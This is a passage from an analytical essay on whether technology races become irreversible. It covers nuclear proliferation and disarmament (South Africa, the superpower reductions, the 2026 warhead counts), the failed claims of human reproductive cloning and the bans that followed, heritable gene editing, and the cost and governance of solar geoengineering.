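Pelopidas uses the counts to challenge the idea that nuclear weapons spread by themselves. Analysts borrowed the word "proliferation" from biology, where it describes multiplying cells, and many came to see the spread of the bomb in the same way. Thomas Reed and Danny Stillman wrote of a "Nuclear Express" that left Berlin in 1938 and never came off the rails. Others picture waves and treat any fall in the number of nuclear states as a trough before the next one, so nothing could count as evidence against their view. Pelopidas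 also notes how experts reacted when events did not fit these views. Intelligence agencies still suspected South Africa of hiding weapons after inspectors had finished there. When American forces found no nuclear weapons in Iraq in 2003, experts suggested that somebody had buried them or moved them to Syria.

Pelopidas's argument about research reactors is weaker. More states gave up their nuclear ambitions after acquiring a research reactor than before, and Pelopidas infers that having a reactor does not make a bomb more likely. But if most states with such ambitions acquired a reactor, most of those that quit would have had one anyway. Testing the inference would require comparing the success rates of states with and without reactors. Mattiacci and Jones use a statistical model in which states can move away from a bomb as well as towards one, and find that nuclear latency, the technical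 ability to build a bomb, makes pursuit and acquisition more likely.

Scheinman (2021) warns that all such statistics rest on very few cases. Only ten states have built nuclear weapons in eighty years, so reclassifying one or two states can change a result.

### Why the cascade did not come

One answer is that the fear of one new nuclear state leading to many made the United States work harder to prevent that spread. Nicholas Miller, an American political scientist, suggested this in the title of a 2014 article, "Nuclear Dominoes: A Self-Defeating Prophecy?", and set out the evidence from government archives in *Nuclear Dominoes, US Nonproliferation Policy, and the NPT* (2015).

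Before China's test, the United States was often ready to tolerate its friends getting the bomb, or even to help them, though it opposed its enemies getting one. President Dwight Eisenhower told advisers in 1957 that pressing France to stop would sacrifice what they had built up in NATO. In 1961 a State Department memorandum recommended helping India to test a bomb before China did. Analysts did not yet expect a cascade. The June 1963 intelligence estimate *Likelihood and Consequences of a Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons Systems* judged that India would probably not start a weapons programme just because China had exploded a device.

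China tested a nuclear weapon in October 1964. Its success suggested that many other countries could build one, because China was poor and no other Asian country had done it. President Lyndon Johnson appointed a committee on proliferation under Roswell Gilpatric, a former deputy defence secretary. Some senior officials still wanted to decide case by case whether to oppose a new nuclear state, and one proposed a pool of nuclear weapons that India or Japan could draw on. McNamara replied that nobody could control "selective proliferation". Once officials believed that a bomb in one friendly country would lead to bombs in several hostile ones, they had a reason to oppose every new nuclear state.

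In its January 1965 report, the Committee on Nuclear Proliferation warned that the world was fast approaching a point of no return in controlling the spread of nuclear weapons. But its members also thought a major American effort had "promise of success in halting or retarding" the spread. They recommended a treaty with the Soviet Union, security guarantees, sanctions and limits on the supply of nuclear technology. By late 1966 the two superpowers had agreed on the core of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in which states without the bomb promise not to get it. The treaty opened for signature in 1968.

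The dates and the officials' language both fit Miller's account, but Miller concedes that officials who already wanted a stricter policy might have used talk of dominoes to get it. Even if fear did change the policy, the prophecy was self-defeating only if the policy changed the outcome. Biggs's test for self-fulfilling prophecies, applied here, is whether more states would have built the bomb if Washington had been calmer.

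American pressure probably did curb the spread of nuclear weapons among the country's allies and clients. The United States pressed both Taiwan and South Korea into ending weapons programmes in the 1970s. *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation* (Miller, 2014) finds that states dependent on the United States became less likely to seek the bomb after it adopted a sanctions policy in the late 1970s, and attributes most of the decline in new attempts to the threat of sanctions. The sanctions it actually imposed mostly failed. *The Right Tool* (Petrovics, 2021) finds that lasting commitments to cooperate work best in rolling back existing programmes and that coercion is the most likely to backfire. The two findings are compatible because states that fear sanctions give up early or never start, so those that continue until sanctions are imposed are the least likely to yield.

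Alliances offer a related explanation. As Bunk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* recounts, the treaty was at first more a signal than a barrier, and much of the restraint came from measures taken after India's 1974 test. The superpowers pressed their allies to stay non-nuclear and offered protection to those that did, while exporters agreed on which equipment to sell only under inspection. The CIA had just named ten candidates, but only Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea have acquired the bomb since. Still, Britain and France built arsenals under American protection, and Egypt gave up its nuclear ambitions without a firm guarantee from anybody. Pelopidas notes that Egypt did so in the early 1970s, after losing a war to Israel and learning more about Israel's own programme, when a domino theory would have predicted that it would speed up.

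Mueller (2009) thinks that most governments never much wanted the bomb, because it has little practical use, and gives only modest credit to efforts to control it. This explains Egypt, and states such as Sweden and Switzerland that began work on a bomb and stopped. It explains Taiwan and South Korea less well, since both wanted the bomb until the United States intervened. Cost also deterred some governments, but it cannot have been decisive for determined ones, since Pakistan and North Korea built the bomb despite being poor.

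Chance also played a part. Iraq was well advanced on a secret bomb project when it invaded Kuwait in 1990, and international inspectors uncovered the programme only after Iraq lost the war that followed. Reiss notes that inspectors and American intelligence had missed or badly underestimated it. If Iraq had waited a few years before going to war, there might well be ten nuclear states today.

According to Squassoni, McNamara's department listed in 1963 what might deter states from building the bomb: cost, lack of military need, legal restrictions, international repercussions, moral pressure and the hope that nuclear weapons would not spread. That last reason works like trust in the stag hunt. Conversely, the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American advocacy group, argues that calling a Middle Eastern cascade unavoidable gives Iran's neighbours an excuse to start one.

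### South Africa takes its bombs apart

South Africa is the only state that has built nuclear weapons and then given them all up. Its apartheid government began the programme in the 1970s and finished six bombs in the 1980s. The bombs used the simplest design, in which a gun barrel fires one piece of highly enriched uranium into another. Enriching the uranium was the hard part and required a purpose-built plant near Pretoria.

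F. W. de Klerk became president in September 1989 and soon decided to end the programme. The reversal then went through these steps:

1. In February 1990 the government shut the enrichment plant, and de Klerk gave written orders to dismantle the bombs.
2. From mid-1990 technicians took the weapons apart, melted down the uranium and returned it to the civilian Atomic Energy Corporation. They finished in 1991.
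3. In July 1991 South Africa joined the NPT as a state without nuclear weapons, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) began to check its nuclear material later that year. The government had not yet told them about the bombs.
4. Staff shredded the design documents and destroyed specialised parts.
5. On 24 March 1993 de Klerk told parliament what South Africa had built and dismantled. Inspectors then visited the weapons sites, compared the plant's production records with the uranium in store, and watched workers fill in the test shafts in the Kalahari desert.

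South Africa dismantled its last bomb less than two years after the order to do so, which shows that it could reverse the capability and that its government would accept the loss. The circumstances were unusually favourable, though. The Cold War was ending, the Cuban troops who had fought South African forces in Angola were leaving, and the government wanted to escape from isolation. Many observers also suspect that it did not want to leave the bombs to a Black majority government. South Africa had no nuclear-armed neighbour either, so it was ending a weapons programme more than withdrawing from a race.

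South Africa could also still reverse its decision to disarm. It kept the uranium, about 220 kilograms by later estimates, which is enough for several bombs, so a new programme could skip enrichment, the slowest step. Shredding the designs would not delay a new programme much, because a gun-type bomb is fairly easy to design again. The shredding also made the inspectors' work harder, since they had to infer from production records what they might have read in the weapons files. Nelson Mandela's government, elected in 1994, left the decision in place, and no later government has reopened it.

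### Forgetting how to build a bomb

In their 1995 article "Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons", the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued that the bomb would, in an important but qualified sense, be uninvented if designing stopped and no new generation learned from the old one. They were answering a common argument that disarmament is futile because nobody can uninvent the bomb. Their case rests on tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing and cannot fully write down. American weapon designers told them that newcomers needed years of apprenticeship before their judgment was any good. Designers learned when to trust a computer's predictions by seeing how real explosions differed from them. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that a later generation could build the bomb again, but would have to repeat part of the original work.

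Their second kind of evidence was historical. Soviet scientists had spies' descriptions of the American plutonium bomb but still didn't test a copy until 1949. Britain had sent scientists to work at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first bombs, yet still needed from January 1947 to October 1952 to test a bomb of its own.

A more recent case supports them. In the 2000s the United States wanted to refurbish an ageing warhead containing a secret material code-named Fogbank. It had stopped making the material around 1989, kept few records and lost nearly all the experienced staff. The new batches did not work properly. After years of delay, engineers discovered that a modern cleaning process was removing an impurity from the ingredients. The impurity had been essential to the old material, though the original workers had not known this.

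There are serious objections. Much of the Soviet and British delay came from producing plutonium, so the delay is weak evidence of how hard the design was. In an experiment that began in 1964, the Livermore weapons laboratory asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from public information. In under three years they produced a plutonium design that the laboratory's experts thought would work. But they did not have to build it, and laboratory staff supplied the results of the tests they asked for. South Africa's bombs show how much a state can do without advanced skills if it has the uranium. A state that expects to rearm can also record its methods, film its veterans and keep a few designers in practice.

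The argument is therefore strongest for compact thermonuclear warheads that must survive a missile flight, and weakest for a crude bomb carried by an aircraft. Lost skills increase the time needed to rebuild weapons, but control over plutonium and enriched uranium probably increases it more.

At the NPT review conference in 2000, governments committed themselves to "irreversible" disarmament without agreeing on what it meant. In *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (2023), Nick Ritchie of the University of York looks beyond the warheads to the whole complex that makes and sustains them, including laboratories, factories, trained people, military units, budgets, and beliefs about security and status. Disarmament becomes harder to reverse as more of this complex disappears and its people and institutions turn to other work. Like Callon, Ritchie treats irreversibility as a matter of degree.

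Past measures can be ranked by how hard they are to reverse. A warhead taken off a missile and stored nearby can be put back within days or weeks. The United States has dismantled thousands of warheads but keeps many of their plutonium cores at a plant in Texas and could reuse them. Between 1993 and 2013, Russia diluted 500 tonnes of weapons uranium, the equivalent of about 20,000 warheads, and sold it as fuel for American power stations. To replace it, Russia would have to enrich new uranium.

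The economist Thomas Schelling raised the main objection to this hope in 2009. In a world without nuclear weapons, Schelling argued, a dozen or more states would keep plans to rebuild them quickly, and in a crisis each would fear that another had already begun. A state that needed years to rebuild would not accept disarmament that the other side could reverse in weeks. The parties would have to give up comparable amounts of capacity together. Inspectors would have to watch factories and staff as well as warheads, and beliefs about status are even harder to inspect.

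### Seventy thousand warheads, then twelve thousand

The American and Soviet arsenals make up most of the history of nuclear racing. *Racing Towards Risk* (Caughley, 2025) reports that the American arsenal peaked at about 31,000 weapons in 1967 and the Soviet one at about 40,000 in 1986. For almost twenty years, the American total fell while the Soviet total rose, which Richardson's runaway model would not predict. But the totals hide the growth that multiple-warhead missiles brought to the American long-range force in the same period.

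Caughley says the first slowdown came in 1972 because both governments recognized that adding weapons did not make either side safer if the other did the same. That year they signed the first agreement to limit long-range missiles. In 1987 they abolished a whole class of medium-range missiles, and in 1991 they capped each side at 6,000 deployed strategic warheads. Their last treaty, New START, lowered the cap to 1,550 and let each side inspect the other's bases. The Week's *The Iran war and the new nuclear reality* reports 328 inspections before Russia suspended its participation in 2023.

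The American and Soviet reductions are the strongest evidence that a race between hostile great powers can reverse. The two countries together had some 70,000 weapons and gave up most of them, partly under treaties and partly through unilateral decisions. Inspectors checked the treaty limits on missiles, launchers and deployed warheads, but neither side watched the other dismantle its warheads. However, the race ran for about four decades before it reversed, and the deepest cuts came as the Soviet Union weakened and then broke up.

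The decline in the world's total number of nuclear warheads has almost stopped. *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), puts the total at 12,187 in January 2026. The breakdown in SIPRI's *Forces nucléaires mondiales* (2026) shows that the number of usable weapons is already increasing.

| Warheads worldwide | January 2025 | January 2026 |
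|---|---|---|
| In military stockpiles | 9,614 | 9,745 |
| Retired | 2,627 | 2,442 |
| Total | 12,241 | 12,187 |

Kristensen and Korda (2026) explain in *World nuclear forces* that the total number of warheads is still falling only because Russia and the United States are dismantling warheads they had already retired. Their combined stock of retired warheads shrank by 265 during 2025. At that rate it would last about nine more years, but Kristensen and Korda expect new warheads to outpace dismantlement before then. Part of the one-year increase of 131 usable weapons reflects a new estimate of Russia's forces, so the increase is weak evidence by itself.

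China's build-up is firmer evidence. SIPRI estimates that China has about 620 warheads, 20 more than a year earlier, and that its arsenal is growing faster than any other. China has built three large fields of missile silos and could have as many intercontinental missiles as the United States or Russia by about 2030. Even if it had 1,000 warheads by then, that would be only about a quarter of the current American or Russian stockpile.

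North Korea is the clearest case of a reversal that failed. In 1994 it agreed to freeze its plutonium programme in exchange for energy aid. The freeze lasted eight years, until the United States accused it of secretly enriching uranium and the agreement collapsed. North Korea left the NPT in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Because it had kept its reactor and specialists, it went from the end of the freeze to a test in under four years. It now has about 60 warheads, according to SIPRI.

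New START expired in February 2026 without a replacement. The Trump administration argued that any new treaty must include China. Caughley explains that three-sided limits are harder to agree on because the United States might want as many weapons as Russia and China combined, while each of them might insist on matching the United States. All three demands can be met only if none of the countries has any weapons.

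### The new warnings

Several experts now think that the race could become impossible to control. In an NBC News interview quoted by The Week, Nikolai Sokov of the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation said governments should start "regulating the nuclear arms race before it becomes irreversible". In *Will we see more nuclear proliferation?* (The Jordan Times, 2025), Joseph Nye, a political scientist and former US defence official, warned that once the norms and institutions against the spread of the bomb begin to erode, the erosion "may be hard to stop". Like Kennedy, both put the point of no return in the future and said what might prevent it. Neither gave a date or a number, so it will be hard to tell whether they were right.

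The Week gives several reasons why other states might want the bomb. The United States and Israel attacked Iran in 2026 during negotiations, and North Korea's leader took the war as proof that he had been right to keep his weapons. Saudi Arabia's crown prince has said that the kingdom will seek a bomb if Iran gets one, and in South Korea support for a national nuclear weapon has reached a record 76.2 per cent. Nye adds that governments know Ukraine gave up its inherited weapons and Russia later invaded despite having given it assurances. Each such example makes disarming look riskier to other states.

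The earlier warnings, in 1963, 1965 and 2004, did not come true, but how reassuring that is depends on the reason. If most governments do not want the bomb, its spread should stay limited. If American guarantees and cooperation between the superpowers were the main reason, the past is a poorer guide to the future, because both are weaker than they were. South Korea is a useful test, since it has wanted the bomb before, has the industry to build one and stopped largely because of the United States. Polls are only a weak sign of what its government would do. A decision to leave the NPT, or to produce plutonium or highly enriched uranium outside inspection, would be much stronger evidence.

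The United States and Russia could still return to the old cap on deployed warheads with little difficulty. According to SIPRI, the United States had 1,770 deployed warheads in January 2026 and Russia had 1,796, not far above the cap, which counted each bomber as a single warhead. Returning to it would mainly involve leaving stored warheads where they are and readmitting inspectors. The Week reports that the United States has set aside money to reopen missile tubes on its submarines, which could help to add nearly 2,000 deployed warheads within a decade, and that Russia could match this from its reserves. If both countries expanded that much, they would have to unload thousands of warheads to get back to the cap.

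## Human cloning: a technique that spread and a use that did not

A nuclear bomb needs plutonium or enriched uranium, which few states can make. Cloning a mammal needs only eggs, a good microscope and a skilled embryologist, so there was more reason to think nobody could stop it. In February 1997 Scottish scientists announced Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell, and people soon predicted cloned babies. Almost thirty years later, there is no confirmed case of a cloned person.

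### How cloning works

Dolly's makers used somatic cell nuclear transfer, which gives an egg the genes of a single body cell instead of a mix from two parents. *Lessons Learned from Somatic Cell Nuclear Transfer* describes the laboratory work:

1. An embryologist removes the chromosomes from an unfertilised egg.
2. The embryologist fuses the emptied egg with a body cell from the individual to be copied.
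3. Electric pulses or chemicals make the egg start dividing, as a sperm normally would.

Researchers who want stem cells stop there and take the embryo apart after a few days. Those who want to produce an animal transfer the embryo to a surrogate mother's womb. Research cloning and reproductive cloning differ only in that last step, and that similarity caused most of the later trouble over the law.

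*Towards Practical Conservation Cloning* dates the first cloned frogs to 1957, but according to *25th ANNIVERSARY OF CLONING BY SOMATIC-CELL NUCLEAR TRANSFER*, nobody ever raised an adult frog from an adult's cell. By the 1980s most biologists thought a mammal could not be cloned from an adult's cell. Ian Wilmut, Keith Campbell and their colleagues at the Roslin Institute cloned one from a cell in a ewe's udder. Sinclair (2021), in *Dolly at 25… is she ‘… still goin’ strong?’*, explains that they wanted a better way to make genetically modified livestock. They fused 277 eggs, got 29 embryos worth transferring, and produced one lamb.

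### The cloned babies that never came

After being wrong about what was impossible, some people now claimed that the use of such technology was inevitable. Lee Silver, a molecular biologist at Princeton, published *Remaking Eden* in 1997. In a passage quoted in the Center for Genetics and Society's *The Threshold Challenge of the New Human Genetic Technologies*, he argues that "the use of reprogenetic technologies is inevitable" because "the global marketplace will reign supreme". By reprogenetics he meant the combination of fertility treatment and genetics, including cloning. Silver set no date, so the claim is hard to test. In *Liberation Biology*, a 1999 interview with Reason, he based it on the history of in vitro fertilisation (IVF). He said that nearly everybody had insisted they would never use IVF, but that people changed their minds after IVF babies were born.

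In January 1998 Richard Seed, a Chicago physicist who had worked on fertility treatment, said he would start cloning a human within 90 days and open a chain of clinics. *Excerpts from Palca's Report* found that Seed had no money, no firm commitment from a doctor and no couple. Later that year, the Associated Press (1998) reported that he had promised a cloned pregnancy within two and a half years and would move to Mexico if Congress stopped him. The Center for Public Integrity, an American investigative newsroom, later found no proof that any such clinic existed in the United States.

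Severino Antinori, an Italian fertility doctor, and Panayiotis Zavos, a reproductive scientist from Kentucky, looked more plausible. In March 2001 they said they would begin cloning within weeks, with 600 to 700 volunteer couples and "unlimited funds". Zavos predicted that once the first cloned baby was born and cried, "the world will embrace it", according to a Reuters story reprinted in GM Watch's *Human cloning to begin "within weeks"* (2001). In April 2002 the German broadcaster DW covered a report that Antinori had announced an eight-week pregnancy. In November he said at a news conference, filmed for Reuters' *ITALY* (2002), that he expected a birth in early January. By May 2004 he spoke of at least three babies and called himself only an adviser. The Center for Genetics and Society knew of no evidence for any of these claims.

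Progress Educational Trust's *More clone claims* records that Zavos broke with Antinori in May 2002 but still called reproductive cloning "inevitable" and guessed that the first baby would come from China. In January 2004 he announced that he had transferred a cloned embryo to a woman. A few weeks later, having published no data, he said in Reuters' *Kentucky Cloning Doctor Says First Attempt Fails* that the pregnancy had failed.

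Clonaid, a company founded by a sect that believes aliens created life on Earth, went furthest, announcing the birth of a cloned girl, "Eve", in December 2002. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Human Clone Is Born, Company Claims*, it said that ten women had received cloned embryos and that five of them had given birth or were still pregnant. That would have been a very high success rate. In pigs, 44 per cent of surrogates have given birth, but only after receiving an average of 97 cloned embryos each. Clonaid promised a DNA test, then said the parents had refused. PBS NewsHour's *Clonaid's Deadline Passes With No Proof of Human Clone* (2003) reports that the journalist who was to arrange the test gave up and could not rule out a hoax. The Center for Public Integrity reported that Clonaid later quoted Brazilian customers about $200,000 per clone.

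Announcements were weak evidence that the race was crowded or nearly over, because they were easy to make and brought worldwide publicity. The Washington Post (2002) recalled that a 1978 book had claimed a human clone, and that a court took three years to declare the claim fraudulent. By 2002 a DNA comparison could have settled such a claim in days, but none of the claimants produced one.

### Bans in many countries, but no treaty

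The announcements did more to promote bans than to advance cloning. Within a week of Seed's announcement, President Bill Clinton, the US Congress and President Jacques Chirac of France were calling for legislation, according to Times Higher Education's *Seed plants an idea* (1998). The article listed only Britain and Germany as having laws against human cloning at the time. The Center for Genetics and Society put the number at about 34 countries by March 2003. By then, 29 European states had signed a Council of Europe protocol against cloning people, and 13 had ratified it.

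Britain's existing law defined an embryo as the product of fertilisation, and in November 2001 the High Court ruled that it therefore did not cover cloned embryos. Less than three weeks later, Parliament passed the Human Reproductive Cloning Act, which made it a crime, punishable by up to ten years in prison, to place in a woman an embryo created by any means other than fertilisation. Scientists could still clone embryos for research under licence. Higher courts later overturned the ruling, and in 2008 Parliament moved the ban into a broader law.

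Hardly anyone in the US Congress defended reproductive cloning, but Congress has never banned it. The House of Representatives voted to ban both reproductive and research cloning, and the Senate could not agree. Some states, including California and Michigan, passed their own bans. The Food and Drug Administration claims authority over cloning, but it told Congress that its role was scientific (FDA, 2001). It can judge a procedure's safety and effectiveness but not its ethics, so its grounds for refusing would weaken if cloning became safer.

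The same quarrel ended the attempt at a treaty. France and Germany proposed a UN convention against reproductive cloning in 2001, but the United States and other countries wanted it to cover research cloning too. After four years of argument, the General Assembly settled for a non-binding declaration calling on states to prohibit human cloning. It passed in March 2005 by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. Britain voted against it. Countries never agreed on a binding global ban, even on reproductive cloning, though almost nobody opposed banning it.

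This looks like one of Merton's self-defeating prophecies, since people who called cloning inevitable provoked the laws against it. Biggs asks whether the outcome would have been different without the prediction. It probably would not have been, at least in the early years, because the people who claimed to be cloning humans were failing even without police intervention.

### The technique keeps spreading

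Nobody stopped animal cloning. Breeders copy prize cattle and horses, laboratories copy genetically modified pigs, and an American company charges about $50,000 to clone a pet dog. Researchers are still trying to make the procedure more efficient. In one part of a 2022 study, *Impact of co-transfer of embryos produced by somatic cell nuclear transfer*, Son, Jeong and colleagues placed 284 fused eggs in 21 surrogate dogs.

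Woo Suk Hwang, who co-wrote that study, had become famous in 2004 for announcing stem cells from a cloned human embryo, a result that was later found to be fabricated. Masahito Tachibana and colleagues in Oregon achieved this in 2013, using embryos they had cloned from foetal and infant cells. Other groups soon did the same with adult cells, as *The novel tool of cell reprogramming for applications in molecular medicine* recounts. The laboratory steps thus work in humans, and any fertility clinic knows how to transfer an embryo, but nobody knows how many of the resulting pregnancies would end in a healthy child.

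Monkey cloning is the closest guide to human cloning. *Embryo-Engineered Nonhuman Primate Models* describes two cloned macaques that Liu and colleagues in Shanghai reported in 2018, and five more, cloned from a gene-edited macaque, that they reported in 2019. The pig figures below come from *Factors influencing the efficiency of generating genetically engineered pigs by nuclear transfer*.

| Experiment | Embryos transferred | Born alive | Rate |
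|---|---|---|---|
| Dolly, 1996 | 29 | 1 | 3.4% |
| Pigs, many experiments pooled | 18,649 | 243 | 1.3% |
| Macaques, 2018, foetal cells | 79 | 2 | 2.5% |
| Macaques, 2018, adult cells | 181 | 2, both soon died | 1.1% |
| Macaques, 2019, gene-edited donor | 325 | 5 | 1.5% |

Only 97 of the 243 live piglets were healthy. Cattle do better, with live births from 5 to 20 per cent of attempts, but the rate for most mammals is still 1 to 3 per cent, according to the 2024 paper *Reprogramming mechanism dissection and trophoblast replacement application*. Many clones die because the placenta develops badly. As a possible partial remedy, the researchers gave cloned rhesus embryos the placenta-forming cells of ordinary embryos. They transferred 11 of these embryos, and one became a healthy monkey that lived for more than two years. One monkey does not prove that cloning is safe, but the medical obstacle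 may be temporary.

### Why nobody has confirmed a cloned person

Legal bans explain less than one might expect about why human cloning did not spread. The 34 countries with bans in 2003 held a minority of the world's people, and those trying to clone humans were always ready to move to a country without one. Bans mattered more to embryologists with careers and licences to lose, who were also the most likely to succeed.

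Revulsion at human cloning deterred the same scientists and doctors. Mainstream scientists informally agreed to a five-year moratorium, much as biologists had paused some gene-splicing work in the 1970s. In ASRM's *Cloning in the News, Again* (2001), American fertility doctors insisted that reputable clinicians had no interest in cloning people. But Silver was right that disgust at IVF had faded once healthy children were born, and disgust at cloning might have faded too.

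No healthy cloned children were born who might have changed people's minds, probably mainly because the procedure was medically dangerous. In the better of the two 2018 macaque series, 21 surrogates received embryos and two infants survived. If humans were similar, about ten women would be needed for each baby. People who wanted to clone themselves would have to use adult cells, and in the other series, which used adult cells, 42 surrogates produced no surviving infants. No ethics committee would approve a procedure with those odds, and few doctors would risk the lawsuits.

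Those reckless enough to try cloning still needed money. The philosopher Philip Kitcher, reviewing Silver's book for the London Review of Books in 1998, called cloning a "sideshow" and expected it to remain marginal because infertile couples would usually have other options. Donor sperm and the injection of a single sperm into an egg already helped most infertile men. Several hundred volunteers, if they existed, were enough for an experiment but too few to support an industry. Kitcher was right about the demand, though he was too hopeful about the technique, which he thought might be as reliable as sexual reproduction within a decade.

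Governments had even less reason to want clones. A cloned soldier would take as long to grow up as any other and would be no more obedient. A country that doesn't clone people loses nothing if its neighbour does, unlike a player in the stag hunt who cooperates alone. Restraint is therefore the better choice whatever the neighbour does, and it requires neither trust nor inspectors.

Most of these restraints would weaken or disappear in a true race. By definition, each side in a race wants the technology for fear of the other, so weak demand and the lack of strategic gain would disappear. Law and revulsion would weaken, since a frightened government can do in secret what it forbids its clinics to do. The Soviet Union built a vast biological weapons programme after signing the 1972 treaty that banned such weapons. Danger would weaken least as a restraint, but its effect would depend on who was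 at risk. Cloning endangers surrogates and children, and governments have often accepted risks to other people. A technology that endangered the decision-makers themselves would give them a stronger reason to stop.

Human cloning was hardly a race. Antinori, Zavos and Clonaid competed for attention, but there is no sign that any serious laboratory or government sped up because of them. The case refutes, at least over three decades, the common belief that if something can be done, somebody will do it. It is much weaker evidence about whether rivals who fear each other can stop racing.

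### Edited children

Kitcher thought the real issue was the choice of children's genes, and competitive pressure is greater there. The economist Lester Thurow, also quoted by the Center for Genetics and Society, imagined in 1999 that parents could add 30 points to a child's IQ. If parents declined, he said, "your child will be the stupidest child in the neighborhood". Families would then compete as states do in a technology race. Nobody can yet add 30 points, but several companies sell tests that rank IVF embryos by disease risk, and some also rank them by predicted intelligence.

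Heritable gene editing, which changes an embryo's DNA in a way that later generations inherit, has already produced children. In November 2018 the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited in an attempt to disable a gene that HIV uses to enter cells. The girls' father had HIV, but clinics could already prevent infection safely, so the editing exposed the girls to risk for very little benefit. A third edited child was born in 2019.

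The world did not embrace the first edited babies in the way Zavos had predicted it would embrace the first cloned one. The university of the scientist who edited them dismissed him, and in December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan. Implanting an edited or cloned human embryo has been a crime since 2021 in China, where Zavos expected the first clone. The Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov said in 2019 that he wanted to edit embryos too, but Russia's health ministry called it premature and he did not go ahead. No other birth of an edited child has come to light.

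The Center for Genetics and Society had warned that cloning and engineering children for desired traits would take humanity across "a threshold of no return". The births of three gene-edited children have not done so, but they were a poor test of Silver's argument from IVF because the edits were clumsy and the children did not need them. Editing that cured a child of a fatal disease would be far harder to condemn. Such cases are rare, since couples at risk can usually test their embryos and choose a healthy one.

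In March 2019 eighteen scientists, including two pioneers of the editing tool CRISPR, called for a worldwide moratorium on heritable editing, and in May 2025 three professional societies for gene and cell therapy proposed one of ten years. That same year, Preventive, a San Francisco start-up, announced that it had raised nearly $30 million to study embryo editing, and said it would not proceed to births unless it could show that editing was safe. Cathy Tie, who launched Manhattan Genomics in 2025, now heads Origin Genomics in New York. Stein (2026) reports in *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* that the company is testing its repair of disease genes and hopes to show that the benefits outweigh the risks.

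Unlike Seed, who had neither money nor a doctor, these companies have investors, trained staff and a tool that improves every year. Two barriers to cloning, medical danger and lack of money, are therefore weakening for editing. Law is now the main barrier, and in the United States it is weak. Since 2015 Congress has used a clause in its budget legislation to stop the FDA from considering any trial that would begin a pregnancy with an edited embryo. The clause lapses unless Congress renews it, and without it the FDA would have to judge an application on safety and effectiveness alone.

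## Solar geoengineering: fears of lock-in before deployment

Solar geoengineering is the deliberate cooling of the Earth by reflecting sunlight. Unlike cloning a child, which would change nothing for people in other countries, it would change the climate for everybody, and a single powerful country might be able to do it. Nobody has yet done it on a scale that would affect global temperatures, but critics have long warned that research alone could commit the world to using it. This makes it a test of whether lock-in can begin before anyone has built very much.

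### Aircraft, sulphur and cost

The leading proposal is stratospheric aerosol injection. Aircraft would carry sulphur to an altitude of about 20 kilometres and release it as sulphur dioxide, which turns into droplets of sulphuric acid that reflect a little sunlight back into space. Large volcanic eruptions cool the planet in the same way. After Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines erupted in 1991, the planet was up to half a degree Celsius cooler for a year or two. The droplets last only about a year, so aircraft would have to keep replacing them to maintain the cooling.

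In *Stratospheric aerosol injection tactics and costs in the first 15 years*, Smith and Wagner (2018) asked aircraft and engine makers what it would take to carry aerosol material into the stratosphere. They concluded that no existing aircraft could carry enough material that high, and sketched a new one weighing about as much as a medium-sized airliner but with twice the wing area and four engines instead of two. Their hypothetical programme would start in 2033 and halve further growth in the warming effect of human emissions.

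| | Year 1 | Year 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Sulphur dioxide released | 0.2 million tonnes | 3 million tonnes |
| Aircraft | 8 | 95 |
| Flights | about 4,000 | about 60,000 |
| Cooling | 0.02°C | 0.30°C |
| Cost that year | $0.3 billion | $4.1 billion |

The average cost is about $2.25 billion a year, after about $3.5 billion spent before the first flight. Aircraft projects often overrun, but doubling the development budget would add only 7 per cent to the total. The estimate excludes monitoring the effects, which could more than double the annual cost. *Who Could Deploy Stratospheric Aerosol Injection?* (Horton, Smith and Keith, 2025) estimates that a programme big enough to cool the planet by one degree would cost tens of billions of dollars a year. Any large economy could still afford that.

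### The free driver

Cutting emissions suffers from free riding. Each country gains from the others' cuts and would rather not pay for its own, so the world does too little. In *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities* (2012), the economist Martin Weitzman described the opposite problem, where injecting particles is so cheap that one state "perceiving itself to be in peril" could do it for the whole planet.

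Suppose three countries want 0, 0.5 and 1.5 degrees of cooling. If each can act alone at little cost, the third cools the planet by 1.5 degrees and the others have no easy way to offset it. The country that wants the most cooling decides for everyone, and the world may get too much. Weitzman proposed that countries vote on the amount, with a supermajority needed to approve it, and showed in a simple model that this rule gives the best result for the group.

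The argument depends on which countries could act alone. In 2018 Smith and Wagner thought that dozens had the money and expertise. In 2025 Horton and two colleagues, including Smith, put the number much lower. They considered a programme that would cool the planet by one degree by 2050. It would need a hundred or more special aircraft, and only about ten countries have an aerospace industry that could build them. The manufacturers depend so heavily on their governments that they would be very unlikely to build the aircraft against official wishes. A country would also have to withstand pressure from others to stop, and Horton and colleagues think only the United States and China could do so against strong opposition. The Salata Institute's *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (2026) likewise reports that rogue actors are unlikely to take control of the planet's temperature.

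The aircraft are therefore a chokepoint, an input that every competitor needs and few suppliers can make. They would also reveal the programme. Smith and Wagner allow seven years to develop them, though a military crash programme could take several years less, and thousands of flights a year from bases in several countries would be impossible to hide. But Horton and colleagues chose to examine a fast, planet-wide programme. More countries might be able to run a slower one, or one confined to the poles.

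One country's ability to go ahead alone would not be enough to create a race. A state that wants a cooler planet gets one even if its rival does the cooling, whereas a state without nuclear weapons gains no protection from its rival's bomb. The state that wants cooling has a reason to hurry only if it cares who sets the temperature, or if it expects its rival to cool the planet in a way that harms its own rainfall. A state that objected to the cooling might also try to warm the planet back up or neutralise the particles. *Stopping Solar Geoengineering Through Technical Means* (Parker, Horton and Keith, 2018) found that such countermeasures might deter a lone actor but might also be politically destabilising. Two states pushing the climate in opposite directions would be much closer to an arms race than two states that both wanted it cooler.

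### Does research lead to use?

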